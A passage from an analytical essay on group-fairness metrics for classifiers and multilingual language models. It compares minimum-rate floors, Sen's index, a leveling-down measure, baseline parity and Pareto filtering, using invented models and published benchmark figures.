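A floor of 62 passes C and fails A, so a floor can favor a trade that the no-harm condition would forbid.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose floors called "minimum rate constraints". The rate can be recall, precision or the share of people who get a positive decision. They tested the idea on the Adult census records by varying a separate cutoff for each group and discarding every classifier that was both less accurate and less fair than another. Then they compared the results of two definitions of fairness, a small gap and a high minimum.

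The first case concerned the share of each group that the classifier labeled as high earners. When fairness was defined as a small gap between the groups' rates, the advantaged group's rate kept falling as the gap narrowed. When fairness was defined as a high minimum rate, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it reached the other group's, and then both rose together.

Requiring equal rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Setting a floor at the rate women reached under that rule gave them the same increase without reducing men's rate or accuracy. Raising the floor to men's original rate made the rates equal, also without a loss to men, but reduced overall accuracy more.

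The second case used the share of lower earners whom the classifier correctly identified. Narrowing the gap tended to lower this rate for the advantaged group, although the results were noisier. Raising the minimum increased the disadvantaged group's rate until the two groups were nearly equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues show results on training data in both cases because test data would have made the pattern less clear. The cases therefore illustrate how floors work, but they are weak evidence of how well floors would work for new people.

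The main drawback of these rules is lower accuracy. More than 75% of the people in the data are not high earners, so a classifier that labeled everyone a high earner would be right less than a quarter of the time. In the invented cancer-screening example, the two alternatives that spared white patients any loss are equivalent to minimum detection rates of 60% and 90%. The 90% minimum leads to the fewest missed cancers, but also to 190 more false alarms than equal rates do. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting if each means another scan, but may not be if each means surgery.

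The rate also has to measure something worth having, since giving everyone a positive result meets any floor on recall or on positive decisions.

All four invented models pass a floor of 50, so it changes nothing. A floor of 60 rules out only D and still allows the move from A to B. Mittelstadt and colleagues avoid that problem by also seeking the highest accuracy. A floor can become too low as models improve. Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94% on GMMLU. If its score in every language is close to that average, it could lose more than 30 points in each one and still pass a floor of 60.

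The tier averages that Uppadhyay and colleagues report show how much the level of the floor matters for real models. A floor of 50 would pass only Qwen3.5 122B and Sarvam 105B, which scored 51.3 and 51.4 in the lowest tier. That is a much better result than under the 22-point gap cap, which passed only Sarvam 30B. But a floor of 52 would fail all seven models, and a floor of 24 would pass them all.

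Enforcing a floor that no model can meet can hurt the people it should protect. Suppose nobody can build a model that scores more than 64 in Amharic, and the floor is 70. Blocking every model would leave Amharic speakers without one. A developer could also drop Amharic from the list of supported languages, and model A would then pass with a minimum score of 80. Whoever sets the floor therefore has to decide which languages count, rather than letting the developer choose.

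Another option is to rank failing models by their total shortfall,

Σ max(0, F − s_g).

With a floor of 70, the totals are 6 for C, 10 for A, 19 for B and 40 for D. A developer can then get credit for progress before reaching the floor, and leveling down never reduces the total. Models that meet the floor all tie at zero, so the rule still needs a second step, such as comparing means. (The two-stage sufficiency view has the same structure.)

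### Measures that combine level and spread

Floors give no credit for improvements above them. An alternative is to put both the level and the spread of the scores into one number. The economist Amartya Sen's index does this by multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient:

S = mean × (1 − G), where G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2n² × mean).

The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of groups. For three groups sorted from lowest to highest, it equals 4(s_3 − s_1), so

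S = (s_1 + s_2 + s_3)/3 − (2/9)(s_3 − s_1) = (5s_1 + 3s_2 + s_3)/9.

This is the earlier formula, mean − λD, with λ = 2/9, which is below the limit of 1/3 for three groups. The weights are in the ratio 5:3:1, as in Buchak's example. Since all three are positive, a loss to any group lowers the index. A scores 70.0, C 69.8, B 62.3 and D 56.0.

With n groups, the weights run from (2n − 1)/n² for the lowest score down to 1/n² for the highest. The lowest score therefore counts five times as much as the highest when there are three groups, and 83 times as much when there are 42. Adding languages to a test changes how large a loss in English can be offset by a given gain in Amharic, even if views about what is fair stay the same. A ten-point loss in the best-served of 42 languages lowers the index by less than 0.006 points if that language remains the best-served. The index does penalize leveling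 down at the top, but a leaderboard with one decimal place would usually not show the penalty.

Uppadhyay and colleagues calculated the index on each benchmark and averaged the results. These are their figures for tests of knowledge and understanding, with means and index values in percent:

| Model | Mean | Gini | Sen's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 74.1 | 0.064 | 69.5 |
| Sarvam 105B | 59.1 | 0.108 | 53.9 |
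| Aya Expanse 32B | 56.2 | 0.112 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 52.5 | 0.118 | 46.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 44.0 | 0.134 | 39.1 |
| Tiny Aya | 42.1 | 0.134 | 36.8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 35.4 | 0.110 | 32.5 |

Sarvam 30B comes last on the index despite its low Gini coefficient. The index ranks these models in the same order as the mean because their means differ much more than their spreads. On reasoning tests, however, Aya Expanse had the highest mean but came third on the index, 0.4 points behind Qwen3.5 122B.

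Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, designed a different measure specifically to expose leveling down. They object to the ratio-based measure of Foulds and colleagues, differential fairness, because it counts a model that scores 50% and 60% for its worst and best groups as fairer than one that scores 65% and 95%. Their alternative uses the error rates of the worst-served group, e_w, and the best-served group, e_b:

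I = α × e_w + (1 − α) × (e_b / e_w).

Lower values count as fairer, and α sets how much the worst group's error matters. The recommended settings for α are 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the application.

The formula does not match the paper's own worked example. As printed, the second term gets smaller when the best group pulls further ahead, so a wider gap counts as fairer. The example, in which the verdict changes at α = 0.81, works only if the second term is 1 − e_b/e_w. The results in the paper's tables, however, are close to what the printed formula gives. With α = 0.5, the two versions rank the invented models in opposite orders:

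| Second term | A | B | C | D | Fairest to least fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_b/e_w, as printed | 0.325 | 0.625 | 0.458 | 0.692 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 − e_b/e_w, as in the example | 0.575 | 0.275 | 0.402 | 0.258 | D, B, C, A |

The version in the example rewards pure leveling down whenever α is below 1. If the worst group's error stays the same, raising the best group's error brings the ratio closer to 1 and improves the result. When α is 1, the rule is group maximin, because only the worst group matters. In the paper's example, the dominated model counts as fairer at all three recommended values of α.

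The printed version penalizes losses to the best-served group, but it can reward a loss to the worst-served group. If model B's Amharic score fell from 60 to 50, its result would improve from 0.625 to 0.59.

In the experiments, the printed version of the new measure detected a general degradation in one case but barely registered it in another. On CelebA, a method called FairGrad raised the false alarm rate from 8% to 14% for the best-served group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-served. Differential fairness improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, while the new measure worsened from 0.31 to 0.40. On a set of written responses about anxiety, FairMixup raised the false alarm rate from 27% to 30% for the best-served group and from 50% to 61% for the worst-served. Differential fairness worsened from 0.38 to 0.58, but the new measure only went from 0.55 to 0.56.

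Maheshwari and colleagues also report the two groups' error rates, which are more useful here than either summary. They count any loss to the best- or worst-served group as leveling down. By that standard, three of the four fairness methods leveled down on each of these datasets.

### Measuring each group against its own baseline

Some gaps exist because a task is harder for one group or less data is available for that group. An evaluator might therefore compare each group with its own baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. Comparing each subgroup's results with and without the constraint would reveal such losses.

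"Parity with a baseline" can mean two things, however. If it means that every group must do at least as well as its baseline, it is the no-harm condition again. If it means that every group must be equally far from its baseline, the formal rule is

|(s_g − b_g) − (s_h − b_h)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups g and h.

This is a disparity cap on changes in scores, and it has the same fault as a cap on the scores themselves. With A as the baseline, a model that scores 80, 70 and 50 has no disparity, because every language lost ten points. A model that scores 90, 80 and 64 has a disparity of four points, because only Amharic gained. A three-point cap would pass the first model and reject the second. The rule also treats A's 30-point gap as the standard to preserve.

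Looking only at the largest shortfall works better. Let t_g be the best score that anyone has achieved for group g, and rank models by

max over g of (t_g − s_g),

with lower values being better. If the best scores are 90, 80 and 64, the largest shortfalls are 4 for A, 10 for C, 24 for B and 32 for D. Making a model worse can never improve its rank, although it can leave the rank unchanged, as under group maximin. The harder problem is estimating t_g, which will be too low for any language that every developer has neglected, as with the performance potential of Hu and colleagues.

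### Discarding dominated models first

Someone who still wants a small gap could first discard every dominated model and then choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. This removes B and D, since A and C each dominate both, and selects C, whose gap is 16 points compared with A's 30. The rule allows trades between groups but never picks a model when another on the list is better for everybody.

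The comparison has to be made group by group. Researchers often compare only overall performance and a fairness score, as Wilms and Heitz do. If those two measures are the mean and the gap, the comparison rules out none of the four invented models, because each step from A to C to B to D lowers the mean and narrows the gap. A developer can therefore accurately call D Pareto optimal on these two measures, although A, B and C each serve every language better than D does.

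Even with group scores, the result depends on which models are submitted. Suppose a rival scores 70 in English, 79 in Hindi and 67 in Amharic, a gap of 12 points. C, with a gap of 16, would lose to it. But if the developer submits only the leveled-down version of C, which scores 74, 74 and 64, that version wins with a gap of 10. The rival doesn't dominate the leveled-down version, which scores 74 in English to the rival's 70. Only C would have eliminated it, and the developer didn't submit C.

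Evaluators can reduce this problem by permanently keeping every released model on the list. A developer could then no longer win by leveling down a released model, but could still win by leveling down a model before its release. Wilms and Heitz likewise note that a frontier built from a limited set of decision rules can't settle whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. For yes-or-no decisions, they can calculate an outer limit from estimates of how the probability of success is distributed in each group, but nobody has a comparable limit for a language model's accuracy in 42 languages.

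Small differences also matter too much. In the tier averages that Uppadhyay and colleagues report, Qwen3.5 122B dominates four of the other six models, including Sarvam 30B. Sarvam 105B remains only because it scored 0.1 points higher than Qwen in the lowest tier, and Aya Expanse only because it scored 0.2 points higher than Qwen in the top tier. The two-step rule would then choose Sarvam 105B, which has the smallest gap of the three remaining models. If Sarvam 105B had scored 0.1 points lower in the lowest tier, the rule would have eliminated it and chosen Qwen. An evaluator could ignore differences smaller than the sampling error, but would then sometimes discard a model that really is better for one group.

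### Publishing every group's change

All these rules require group scores, and the no-harm condition requires them for two models. Publishing both sets lets readers see how a gap became smaller. The amount by which it narrows is always the fall in the highest score plus the rise in the lowest:

D_before − D_after = (max_before − max_after) + (min_after − min_before).

| Change | Fall in highest score | Rise in lowest score | Gap narrows by |
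|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| A to C | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| A to D | 32 | −5 | 27 |

Ranking the three changes by how much they narrowed the gap puts the change to D first and the change to C last. The two middle columns show that only the change to C involved a gain for the worst-served language. Those columns leave out Hindi, and a change can alter which group has the highest or lowest score, so a report should list every group.

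A useful report would give the number of right answers each group gained and lost between the two versions on the same items, so that readers can judge whether a change is larger than chance would explain. It should also describe the other versions the developer tested, because readers can't tell from the scores of A and C alone that the developer could have served Amharic speakers with C and everyone else with A.

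Such a report takes little extra work, since the developer needs the group scores to calculate the gap anyway. For FairGrad on CelebA, it would show that the gap in false alarm rates fell from 28 points to 25 because the rate rose by six points for the best-served group and by three for the worst-served.
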